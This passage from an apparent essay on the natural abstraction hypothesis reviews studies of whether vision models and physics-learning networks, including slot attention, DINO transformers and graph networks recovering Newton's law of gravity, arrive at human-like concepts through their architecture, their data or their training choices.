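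The transformers learned the human arrangement without any change to their layers, so their architecture had not prevented it. But this agreement is not evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the researchers produced it by training the models on human judgements.

### Predicting brain activity after training

Comparisons with the brain give a similar result, though researchers again have to account for the effect of their fitting. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine networks with between 8 and 201 layers. They scanned 24 people looking at 62 pictures and used representational similarity analysis to compare the networks with inferior temporal cortex. They also reweighted each network's main features to bring its table of dissimilarities closer to the brain's, then tested the result on people and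 pictures not used in the fitting.

Without training or adjustment, the networks explained on average 12 percent of the variation that a perfect model could explain. Training alone raised this to 19 percent, adjustment alone to 21 percent, and both together to 48 percent. Before adjustment, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed from each other by more than people do, but afterwards none did. Some of the convergence therefore came from the brain data used in the adjustment.

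All nine networks were convolutional and had learned to label nearly the same ImageNet pictures. The study shows that depth and wiring matter little when convolution, data and task stay the same. It doesn't show what happens without convolution.

In *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) compared how well different models predicted activity in human visual cortex. From a set of 224 models, they chose subsets that differed in one respect at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers did almost equally well, as did models trained on pictures alone and models trained on pictures with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

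This is strong evidence against the prediction, but the standard methods for comparing models with the brain may be too flexible. Conwell and colleagues suspected this because many models reached similar scores despite clearly different internal representations. If a method can fit almost any good representation to the brain, it would also hide a real difference between architectures.

In *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people. They used centred kernel alignment, which doesn't involve fitting a formula to the brain data. Vision models that performed better were also more like the brain, with a correlation of 0.53, or 0.31 after allowing for model size. But when the researchers looked at which of 180 cortical regions each model matched best, the models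 grouped first by architecture, then by whether they handled pictures or text. Models with similar overall scores can evidently resemble different parts of the brain. These results call for some caution because centred kernel alignment belongs to a family of scores that can rise with a network's width alone.

The amount of training data may explain why architecture matters in some comparisons and hardly matters in others. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), networks with strong built-in structure, such as ResNets, matched the brain better when training data were limited. Vision transformers needed more data to reach the same level, and larger training sets eventually reduced the differences.

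Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, studied this process in DINOv3, a family of vision transformers that learn from pictures without labels. They trained eight versions, varying the size, the amount of training and the kind of pictures, and used a fitted linear formula to predict brain activity from each. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it. The average is low because it includes all of the cortex, and the correlation reached 0.45 in the best-predicted spot. Size mattered less than training, as the smallest version, with 21 million weights, scored 0.096 and one with 1.1 billion scored 0.107.

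Training also made the network's order of processing resemble the brain's. In the trained network, early layers best predicted activity close to primary visual cortex and soon after a picture appeared, while later layers best predicted activity in more distant regions and at later times. The untrained network's order was, if anything, slightly reversed, so having layers guaranteed an order of processing but not one that matched the brain's. When Raugel and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven other models, including convolutional ones, the trained versions had similar scores while the untrained ones varied more widely.

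Convolutional networks differ from the brain even in how they handle changes in an object's appearance, where their built-in structure should help most. *Limits to visual representational correspondence* reports that in 14 such networks, the representation of an object became less tolerant of these changes from lower to higher layers, whereas in people it becomes more tolerant from lower to higher visual areas. A network trained on labels can label every view of a chair "chair" without keeping the relations among chairs, cups and shoes the same from one view to the next.

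### Shape and texture

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet also disagree with people about what makes an object the thing it is. The standard evidence is the cue-conflict test of Geirhos and colleagues, which uses software to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a knife with an elephant's skin. Most people call the picture a knife, while a typical convolutional network calls it an elephant. The usual score is

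shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the pictures that a network labels by shape and N_texture those that it labels by texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), people score about 95 percent.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) looked for the cause of texture bias in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their standard ResNet-50 chose the shape label for 11.7 percent of the pictures and the texture label for 48.4 percent, so its shape bias was 11.7/(11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5 percent. This score excludes the other 40 percent of the pictures, for which the network chose neither label.

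Convolution could explain why image models favour texture over shape, since small filters suit fur and skin better than whole outlines. Hermann and colleagues tested this by comparing a ResNet-50 with a version in which attention replaced every convolution. The shape bias was 23.2 percent with convolution and 20.2 percent with attention. The attention layers still covered only a small neighbourhood of each point, so the comparison tests the effect of convolution's fixed filters but not of locality.

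Other experiments show that convolutional networks can use shape. One used large letters made of many copies of a small letter, such as an H built from little S's. Networks trained to name the large letter were at least as accurate as networks trained to name the small one. In another, a linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet identified the shape in 77.9 percent of cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6 percent. The later layers, which produce the label, made little use of this shape information.

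Data augmentation had a much larger effect than architecture. Engineers commonly train on random crops, which may contain as little as 8 percent of a picture. Such a crop of a dog often shows fur and no outline, so texture becomes the safer clue. Hermann and colleagues changed the augmentation of a ResNet-50 step by step, keeping each change as they added the next:

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
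|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distorted colours added | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Altered copies used more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The same convolutional architecture can therefore learn to classify images mainly by texture or mainly by shape, depending on which altered copies of images it is trained on. Relying on shape somewhat reduced accuracy on ImageNet, where texture helps identify objects.

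CORnet-S, a convolutional network modelled on the primate visual system, didn't prefer shape either. It had the best score on a standard set of brain comparisons among the three CORnet models that Hermann and colleagues tested, but its shape bias was only 20.3 percent.

Recent work has cast doubt on the cue-conflict test. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people identified the shapes and textures in the test's pictures. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. With a new set of pictures, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. If people can't agree on which texture a picture has, a network that misses the texture may not be showing a preference for shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* points out another problem with the usual pictures,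 which have the conflicting texture in the background as well as on the object. Removing it from the background raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as special training on restyled pictures did.

Asking whether current models can use shape is safer than ranking them by one percentage. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether recent transformers use shape to separate an object from its background. Most of them did, whether they were trained on labelled images, images alone or images with text. In several models, replacing the textures with random ones made no difference. The models showed no sign of using a shape's symmetry as a clue, but researchers also dispute how much people use it. These results make it hard to describe modern vision models as mainly texture-driven. They don't show that the models would choose shape over texture when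 the two conflict, since Hermann's AlexNet also contained shape information that it seldom used.

Changing a network's visual input during training is still an effective way to make it respond to images more like people do. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks that came to rely on shape after training on pictures presented in a way modelled on how human vision develops.

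### Geometric concepts

People also have spatial concepts more abstract than the shapes of objects, such as parallel lines and right angles. In *Alignment of CNN and Human Judgments of Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Upadhyay, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) tested five convolutional networks on 43 of these concepts. In each odd-one-out trial, five of six pictures showed a concept, such as a four-sided figure, and the sixth did not. Guessing would be correct 16.7 percent of the time.

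The best network, ResNet-18, identified the odd picture 40 percent of the time. It scored 75 percent on Euclidean geometry, which includes items about lines that cross, and 12.5 percent on geometric transformations such as rotation. Participants from the Mundurucu, an Amazonian people, had little or no schooling. They also scored highest on Euclidean geometry, at 84 percent, and lowest on transformations, at 35 percent.

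Upadhyay and colleagues put the Mundurucu's overall accuracy at 90.7 percent, which can't be right if the Mundurucu scored 84 percent in their best category. The Mundurucu did better than chance on 39 of the 43 concepts, which is also 90.7 percent. People are still clearly more accurate than the networks, but by less than the reported figure suggests.

The architecture probably favours some of these concepts. Small filters readily detect edges and their angles, which would help with straight and crossing lines. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that training for invariance has made the networks unable to detect the transformations that the task tests. In ResNet-18, results worsened in later layers only for transformations, as one would expect if the network gradually discards this information. Built-in shift symmetry can explain only part of the weakness, because it covers movements of the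 whole picture but not rotations or changes in the relative position of two figures. Augmentation may account for some of the rest.

The test has only one item per concept, so results for single categories are unreliable. A score of 12.5 percent, for example, means one correct answer out of eight. Three of the five networks got none of the three symmetry items right, a result that random guessing would produce 58 percent of the time. Scores also varied erratically with network depth, at 40 percent for ResNet-18, 24 percent for ResNet-34 and 38 percent for ResNet-152.

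In early results with transformers, a standard vision transformer scored 48 percent and DINOv2 scored 50 percent, both higher than all the convolutional networks. The gap is only a few items, and DINOv2 was trained on far more images. Still, if convolution were the source of human-like geometry, we would expect the convolutional networks to score higher.

### Photographs, labels and altered copies

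Trained transformers and convolutional networks may agree with people equally well because they learned the same structure in the world. But they also share a good deal of human input, which replacing convolution with attention does not remove. Both learn from pictures that people chose to take, often with labels or captions that people wrote, and from copies of those pictures altered in ways that engineers chose.

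Raugel and colleagues measured how the type of training image affects a network's similarity to the brain. They trained three identical DINOv3 networks on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. Training made all three networks more brain-like, but the one trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best in every region studied, including primary visual cortex.

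The network trained on everyday photographs may owe part of its advantage to the test, because the people in the scanners were also looking at everyday photographs. The improvement in the other two networks is more informative about the natural abstraction hypothesis. Images of cells and of landscapes seen from above have little in common with everyday scenes, yet training on them helped to predict how people's brains respond to those scenes. The partial match in early visual areas suggests that the useful part of what these networks learned was mostly simple image structure, not concepts such as "chair".

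Labels seem to matter less than one might expect. DINOv3 was trained without them. In the odd-one-out task, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, using SimCLR, scored 56.4 percent after fitting, compared with 56.0 percent for one trained with labels. Without fitting, the network trained with labels scored higher, at 51.0 percent against 47.3 percent. The task may favour networks trained on labels or captions, because every object in THINGS has an English noun.

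SimCLR depends on augmentation because it rewards a network for giving similar representations to differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same picture. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) also rewarded similar representations, but for video frames close together in time. They trained vision transformers on video from head-mounted cameras, then tested them on 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Before training, the transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training, the three largest of the four model sizes grouped them by shape.

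But the training also distorted the colours in 80 percent of the images and turned 20 percent grey. This teaches a network that colour is unreliable, which pushes it to rely on shape. Pandey and colleagues found that a simulated retina, with the human eye's uneven distribution of colour-sensitive cells, could replace these artificial changes. The pressure towards shape would then come from the anatomy of the eye rather than from an engineer, although it would still be copied from people.

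The transformers learned to group by shape even from a simulated chick's chamber containing a single object, provided they saw the object from many viewpoints. They failed to learn shape when the researchers limited where the simulated chick could look or move.

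## Objects: networks with object slots and networks without them

People see a table set for breakfast as a mug, a plate and a spoon, each of which could move without the others. Some designers give a network input that is already divided into objects, such as a graph with planets as nodes or a chess position with the pieces on separate input planes. Others supply only pixels but build the network so that it has to describe every picture as a small set of separate, interchangeable things. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, the best-known design of this second kind.

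### How slot attention works

A slot is a list of numbers meant to describe one object. A convolutional network first turns the picture into a list of features for each position, including where that position is. The slot attention module then draws starting values for a fixed number of slots, all from the same bell curve, and updates them several times (three during training).

Each update begins by scoring how well every slot matches every position. If M(i, j) is the score of slot j at position i, the slot's share of that position is

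a(i, j) = e^M(i, j) / Σ_l e^M(i, l)

where l runs over all the slots. The shares at each position add up to 1, so one slot can gain only if others lose. Three slots with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 4, that slot's share becomes 0.94 and the other two are left with 0.06 between them. This is the competition between slots. Ordinary attention makes the shares add up over positions instead, which would let several slots claim the same region, and the module did much worse when Locatello and colleagues tried it that way.

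Each slot then averages the features of all positions, weighted by its shares, and a small network combines this average with the slot's old values. A slot with most of the share at a red cube's positions now resembles the cube's features more closely, so its shares there tend to grow in the next round.

Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which sets how much that slot contributes to each pixel. The masked pictures add up to a reconstruction of the original image, and training reduces the difference between the two.

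The built-in symmetry is that slots can be swapped. If P reorders the positions and Q reorders the slots' starting values, then

SlotAttention(P · inputs, Q · slots) = Q · SlotAttention(inputs, slots)

The module is therefore invariant to the order of its inputs and equivariant to the order of its slots. This is true for any weights, because all slots share them and the sum over slots is the same in any order. Any slot can hold any object, and an engineer can add slots after training. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when given eleven slots.

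The symmetry also has a drawback, since two slots with identical values must receive identical updates. Random starting values don't fully solve this. *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can become similar after a later update and are then hard to separate.

### What the designer still decides

The designer chooses the number of slots. Locatello and colleagues used seven slots for scenes with up to six objects, six for scenes with up to five, and four for scenes with three. A rough upper limit is enough, since using eleven slots instead of seven made the results only slightly worse. They also cropped one set of pictures to bring out the objects in the centre.

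None of these choices defines an object. Locatello and colleagues say that the module doesn't distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by region, and that only the training task pushes it towards objects. In one of five training runs on Tetrominoes, a set of pictures of simple blocks, it cut the pictures into stripes, even though that run had the same swap symmetry and data as the others. But dividing these pictures into objects does describe them better. The stripes gave clearly worse reconstructions, so the researchers could recognise the failure without knowing where the objects were.

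The usual score for such divisions is the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same pixels match. It is 0 for a random grouping and 100 percent for a perfect one. CLEVR6 contains computer-drawn scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders, and Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes.

| Method | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 98.8% | 91.3% | 99.5%, without the striped run |
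| IODINE, an earlier object-based method | 98.8% | 76.7% | 99.2% |
| Slots in a fixed order | 60.4% | 60.3% | 25.1% |

In the last row, a fully connected network replaces slot attention and fills the slots in a fixed order. It lacks the swap symmetry, the competition and the repeated updates, so the table can't show which of these matters most. Another test suggests that simple grouping accounts for much of the score. When Locatello and colleagues reduced slot attention to a version of k-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters, it still reached 75.5 percent on CLEVR6.

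The scores also exclude the background. Slot attention usually spreads a plain background over all its slots, whereas people see it as one surface behind the objects, so a score near 100 percent overstates its agreement with human perception.

### Slots on real photographs

Results on real photographs are much weaker. *Benchmarking and Analysis of Unsupervised Object Segmentation from Real-world Single Images* (2023) shows that slot attention divides simple synthetic scenes perfectly but clearly fails on real ones. One likely reason is the training task. In a synthetic scene, each object has a fairly uniform colour, so a slot that groups similar pixels has found an object. A real dog may have white and brown patches and stand on brown grass, so grouping similar pixels may split the dog or merge part of it with the grass.

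*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) found that training slots to reconstruct the image was not enough to separate the objects in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with several objects each. Its method, DINOSAUR, instead trains the slots to reconstruct features from DINO, a separate network trained on unlabelled photographs. These features tend to be alike within an object even where its colours differ. The designers again chose the number of slots for each dataset, using seven for COCO and six for PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs.

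Scores on photographs are still far below those on synthetic scenes. *HSA* (2026), a slot method that uses a small amount of supervision, reached 42.7 percent on COCO, again without counting the background, the best score among the methods compared. On photographs, DINO, a vision transformer without slots, does part of the grouping before the slots begin.

### Why pictures alone cannot separate colour from position

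Designers have also tried to make networks separate the properties of a scene, so that one number represents colour, another position, and so on. Researchers call such a representation disentangled. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that a method can't learn one from unlabelled data without an inductive bias that favours the right separation.

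A picture with one dot is enough to show the idea. Suppose that the dot's colour c, from blue to red, and its position p, from left to right, vary independently, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. The probability density of a pair (c, p) is

(1/2π) e^(−(c² + p²)/2)

This depends only on how far the point (c, p) is from the origin, so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. Now rotate them by 45 degrees to get two new factors:

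u = (c + p)/√2 and v = (p − c)/√2

Since u² + v² = c² + p², the new factors u and v also vary independently and follow the same bell curves. Choosing u and v therefore produces the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as choosing c and p. But u and v each mix colour and position. If c rises by 1 while p stays the same, u rises by 0.71 and v falls by 0.71.

A network that has learned u and v can reconstruct the pictures as well as one that has learned c and p. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the result holds even with infinitely many examples. It also holds for factors that don't follow bell curves, because one can stretch any independent, continuous factors into bell curves, rotate them and undo the stretching. Almost any angle works, so there are infinitely many possible mixtures.

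The theorem covers every possible way of generating data, and the real world may be an easier case. A program that draws a dot is probably shorter when written in terms of colour and position than in terms of u and v, so a learner that prefers short descriptions could find the separation people use. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could make this argument if many kinds of learner share the preference, though the preference would still be an inductive bias.

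Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with the same convolutional architecture. Each model compressed a picture into ten numbers and reconstructed the picture from them, with a penalty meant to make the numbers vary independently. The researchers combined six methods, six strengths of penalty, seven collections of pictures and 50 random starting points.

The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors. Including penalty strength raised this to 59 percent, and the random starting point accounted for the remaining 41 percent. Because of this randomness, a run with a bad setting often beat a run with a good one. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. Settings that had worked on one collection did at least as well as a random choice on a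 different collection only 59 percent of the time, even with the same measure of success.

When the factors in such a model match ours, something besides the data must explain the match. The architecture, the penalty or luck could have produced it, or a researcher could have trained 50 models and kept the one whose factors looked most familiar.

Other researchers supply the missing information through the data. *LinSlot* (2026), a method for finding objects and their attributes, uses pairs of images that differ in only one attribute of one object. These pairs distinguish colour from a mixture of colour and position, but whoever made them had already decided what counts as one attribute.

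### Object outlines in transformers without slots

In DINO, two copies of a vision transformer see different crops of the same photograph, and one copy learns to match the other's output. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, noticed that the trained network outlined objects without having been shown any outlines. The outline comes from the class token, which summarises the whole picture. *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) explains how to obtain it by measuring how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last layer, averaging over the attention heads, and keeping the patches above a threshold. Transformers trained on labels and convolutional networks showed objects less clearly.

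Later comparisons found the effect in more networks. *Teaching Matters* (2022) found that attention maps from three other label-free methods overlapped with objects about as well as DINO's. One of these methods, MAE, hides most of a picture and trains the network to fill it in. *ViTAMINS* (2026) also reports a clear split between foreground and background in transformers trained without DINO's method of matching two copies of a network.

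Outlining the main object is much less than dividing the scene into objects. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) describes DINO's attention as going to the foreground object even when the attending patch is in the background. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, a network could do this without representing which patches belong to the dog and which to the bicycle.

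Engineers may have to protect this kind of structure during training. Siméoni and colleagues (2025) found that in DINOv3, the most recent model in the series, the features of individual patches get worse during long training runs. They added a term to the training objective, called Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in a reference copy of the network. The term doesn't specify which patches belong together, but they added it to get good features for every patch.

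### Which patches belong to the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested directly for a division into objects. They took the network's activity x and y for two patches of a photograph and trained a probe to estimate the probability that both belong to the same object:

σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a single number, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe is a little more complex than a linear one because it multiplies the two patches' activities. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer of each of four large transformers.

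| Transformer | What it learned from | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pairs of crops, no labels | 90.2% |
| ImageNet classifier | Labels | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 76.3% |

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" would be right 72.6 percent of the time. A simple threshold on the distance between the two patches' representations reached 77.2 percent. MAE is close to these baselines and DINOv2 is well above them. All four networks are transformers of similar size, so whether a network represents objects depends on its training and is not guaranteed by the architecture.

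The probe might only detect that two patches both look like parts of a car. To check this, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. The middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished the identical cars, but the later layers increasingly grouped all the cars together. Information about position must have helped in the middle layers, because without it a transformer would give two identical patches identical outputs.

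The network also seems to use this information. When Li and colleagues took the part of the activity that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches of a picture, accuracy at marking out individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 percent, and the error on DINO's own training task rose. But the probe learned from pictures in which people had marked the objects, so it shows that a simple formula can recover our division into objects, but not that the network would divide the scene this way by itself.

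In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) studied what transformers rely on to divide an image into objects. Gestalt psychologists in the early twentieth century described rules by which people group what they see, such as grouping things that are close together, alike or part of one continuous line. Tartaglini and Lepori trained probes on pictures of two identical blobs, then rotated or rearranged the patches to break up the blobs' outlines. Accuracy usually fell but stayed far above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the transformers relied on continuous outlines as well as on nearness or similarity. Some attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, responded specifically to lines that continue from one patch into the next. Because nobody built this rule into the transformers, it is a good candidate for unforced agreement with people.

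The agreement weakens with distance. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe judges two patches of one object to belong together when they are d patches apart. The result follows

P = a e^(−d/λ) + c

In DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On another collection, accuracy for pairs from the same object fell from 97.5 percent for the smallest objects to 61.6 percent for the largest, whereas people easily see that both ends of a bus belong to the same object.

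Some decline is expected because neighbouring patches look alike, but Singal links the constant c to the kind of object. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, than objects of different classes. A simple similarity measure showed only about half that gap. At long range, then, these transformers represent an object's class better than they represent which individual object it is.

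### Whether slots are still needed

For simply separating objects, general segmentation models now work better than slots. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared the two on synthetic scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects, measuring how well the best-fitting predicted mask overlapped each object. The best slot method scored 29.9 percent. The segmentation models HQES and Segment Anything scored 63.8 and 69.7 percent, although neither had trained on these scenes.

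The segmentation models learned from large collections of pictures in which the objects were already marked. Humans therefore still contributed their concept of an object, through the training data rather than the architecture, which limits what these models can show about natural concepts. This is not a drawback for engineering, and Rubinstein and colleagues argue that researchers should use all available data.

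Slots can still help a network reason about new combinations. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to answer questions about synthetic scenes, then tested them on objects whose shape, size and material were familiar but had never occurred together. One version received DINOv2's features for 256 patches. The other received seven slots computed from those features. These are the results for one of the three artificial worlds, where harder training sets contain fewer combinations:

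| Answering network | Training set | Patches | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Easy | 69.5% | 76.5% |
| Two layers | Medium | 58.8% | 71.1% |
| Two layers | Hard | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Five layers | Easy | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| Five layers | Medium | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| Five layers | Hard | 55.4% | 55.5% |

Slots helped most when the answering network was small. With a larger network and varied data, the patches did as well or better. In the other two worlds, the differences were at most 3.5 points. Like convolution, slots reduce the data and computation a network needs, and a less structured network can make up much of the difference with more of both.

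A designer can also restrict what the network does with separate things. In *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases Towards Abstract Geometric Regularity*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained networks to remember a geometric figure and find it among six. A network that could use only the similarity between the remembered figure and each choice came close to human accuracy. One that received all the features directly fell well short, although both had learned the training examples almost perfectly. Building comparison into the network therefore favoured agreement with people.

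### Photographs framed around one object

DINO has no slots, but its training method treats two crops of a photograph as views of the same thing. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) points out that this suits ImageNet, where a picture usually shows a single object near the centre. Random crops nearly always contain part of that object, so a network can give both crops the same output by representing the object and ignoring its surroundings. The photographer's choice of object and the engineer's choice of cropping rule therefore give the network a strong hint about what an object is.

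The probe results fit this explanation. DINOv2 learned from matching crops, the classifier from labels that name objects, and CLIP from captions that mention them. MAE had none of these and showed the weakest signal. MAE and DINO share a simpler ability, outlining the main object, and the framing of the photographs may be enough to produce it. If the object is usually in the middle, attention to the middle of the picture overlaps with it.

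Researchers disagree about how much it matters that training pictures are centred on objects. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* concludes that aggressive cropping is harmful unless they are. In *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), crops chosen around objects worked better than random crops of whole scenes for classifying pictures, detecting objects and segmenting them. But *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2021) compared contrastive training on equal numbers of ImageNet pictures and crowded scenes, and found that it doesn't suffer from crowded scenes. Crops of the same scene usually overlap, and crops that don't overlap still share lighting and viewpoint. These studies tested how useful the features were for later tasks, not whether the networks represented which patches belong together.

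Newer models train on more varied pictures, but people still choose those pictures. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), DINOv3 trained on 1.689 billion images selected from public Instagram posts.

A stricter test would train a transformer on video from a camera that nobody aims, have it match successive frames instead of crops, and then apply the same-object probe. Rubinstein and colleagues note that infants don't learn from still pictures alone and that motion and depth help them tell objects apart. The parts of a mug move together however the picture is framed, so video could teach a network about objects without a photographer's help.

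## Planetary motion: Newton's laws built in, left out and partly restored

People can disagree about where one object ends and another begins, but physicists agree on the concepts that describe a planet's orbit. In Newton's theory every body has a mass, and any two bodies attract each other with a force

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Newton's second law of motion says that a body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass. His third law says that the forces two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite.

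Researchers have trained one network with both laws of motion built in, another with neither, and several more with a few general assumptions restored. The data differed between experiments, which complicates the comparison, but all the orbits followed the same law of gravity.

### A graph network with two laws built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network represents each body as a node in a graph and links every pair, which makes 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 links. For each link, a small neural network takes the position of one body relative to the other and computes a vector that serves as the force between them.

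The rest of the calculation is fixed. The second body of each pair gets the same vector with the opposite sign. The network then adds up the vectors acting on each body and divides the total by a number v that belongs to that body:

a_i = (1/v_i) Σ_j F_ij, with F_ji = −F_ij

Here a_i is the predicted acceleration of body i, and F_ij is the vector for body j's pull on body i. Training adjusts the numbers v along with the network's weights until the predicted accelerations match the real ones. Because v divides a force to give an acceleration, it can only represent mass.

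Lemos and colleagues also randomly rotated the whole solar system at every training step. They gave positions to the network in spherical coordinates, as two angles and the logarithm of the distance.

They then used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched the trained force function. This method searched more than a hundred million combinations of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, favouring formulas that were both accurate and short. The best formula was Newton's law of gravity, with a value of G close to the true one.

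The network's learned masses were off by 9.1 percent on average. When the researchers replaced the small neural network with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6 percent. The worst estimates were for bodies that hardly affect any others in the data, such as Venus, which has no moon. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from.

Lemos and colleagues write that their result "was only possible through the use of inductive biases". They name Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry, and add that the choice of coordinates made learning easier.

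### Which parts of the theory came from the data

The table divides Newton's theory according to how much of each part the designers had supplied.

| Part of the theory | What the designers supplied | Agreement with physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies are the basic units | One node per body | Guaranteed |
| Each body has one fixed number that resists acceleration | One number per body, which divides the force | Guaranteed |
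| Forces are equal and opposite, and add up | Fixed steps in the calculation | Guaranteed |
| Absolute position doesn't matter | Relative positions as input | Guaranteed |
| Direction in space doesn't matter | Randomly rotated training data | Favoured |
| Force depends on a power of the distance | Logarithms and a preference for short formulas | Favoured |
| The force falls with the square of the distance | Nothing specific | Unforced |
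| The mass of each body | Only the Sun's value, as the unit | Unforced |

The guaranteed parts also make the network conserve momentum. If we multiply each body's acceleration by its v and add up the results, the total is zero because every force cancels against its opposite. For example, if two bodies have v equal to 1 and 3 and the force between them is 6, their accelerations are 6 and −2, and 1 × 6 + 3 × (−2) = 0. A network of this design conserves momentum even with random weights, so we would learn nothing about the solar system from finding that the trained network does too.

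The logarithms favour a particular kind of law. Taking the logarithm of Newton's formula gives

log F = log(G m₁ m₂) − 2 log r

which is a straight line in log r, and straight lines are easy for a network to learn. Any other power of the distance would also give a straight line, with a different slope. The formula search has a similar preference, since it can build whole-number powers of r by multiplying and dividing but has to approximate anything else.

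Cranmer, Xu and colleagues had earlier trained similar graph networks on simulated worlds with different force laws (*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, 2019). In one world the force fell as 1/r, and the formula search recovered a 1/r law, so the exponent followed the data rather than any preference for the inverse square in the design.

The same experiment shows how much the concept of force owes to the design. Cranmer and colleagues did not build in the division by mass. Their network computed a list of numbers e for each link, called a message, added up the messages reaching each body, and passed the total to a second neural network φ, which gave the change in velocity. For this to work perfectly with any number of bodies, φ must turn the sum of two messages into the sum of two forces:

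φ(e₁ + e₂) = φ(e₁) + φ(e₂)

This makes φ linear. If the message also has exactly as many numbers as space has dimensions, it must be a fixed linear transformation of the true force. The trained networks' messages matched the forces in this way.

A network with longer messages can pass on each body's properties and calculate the force later. Such networks became much less accurate on systems with more bodies than they had seen in training. Short messages thus led the network towards the physicist's concept of force, which also generalized better to new cases.

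### A transformer trained on positions

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) left out all of this structure. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins like words. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from all the earlier ones, without giving it any masses, velocities or forces.

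Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions. When predicting one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that the planet stays put. But good predictions don't require Newton's theory. Kepler predicted orbits accurately before Newton by treating them as ellipses with the Sun at one focus.

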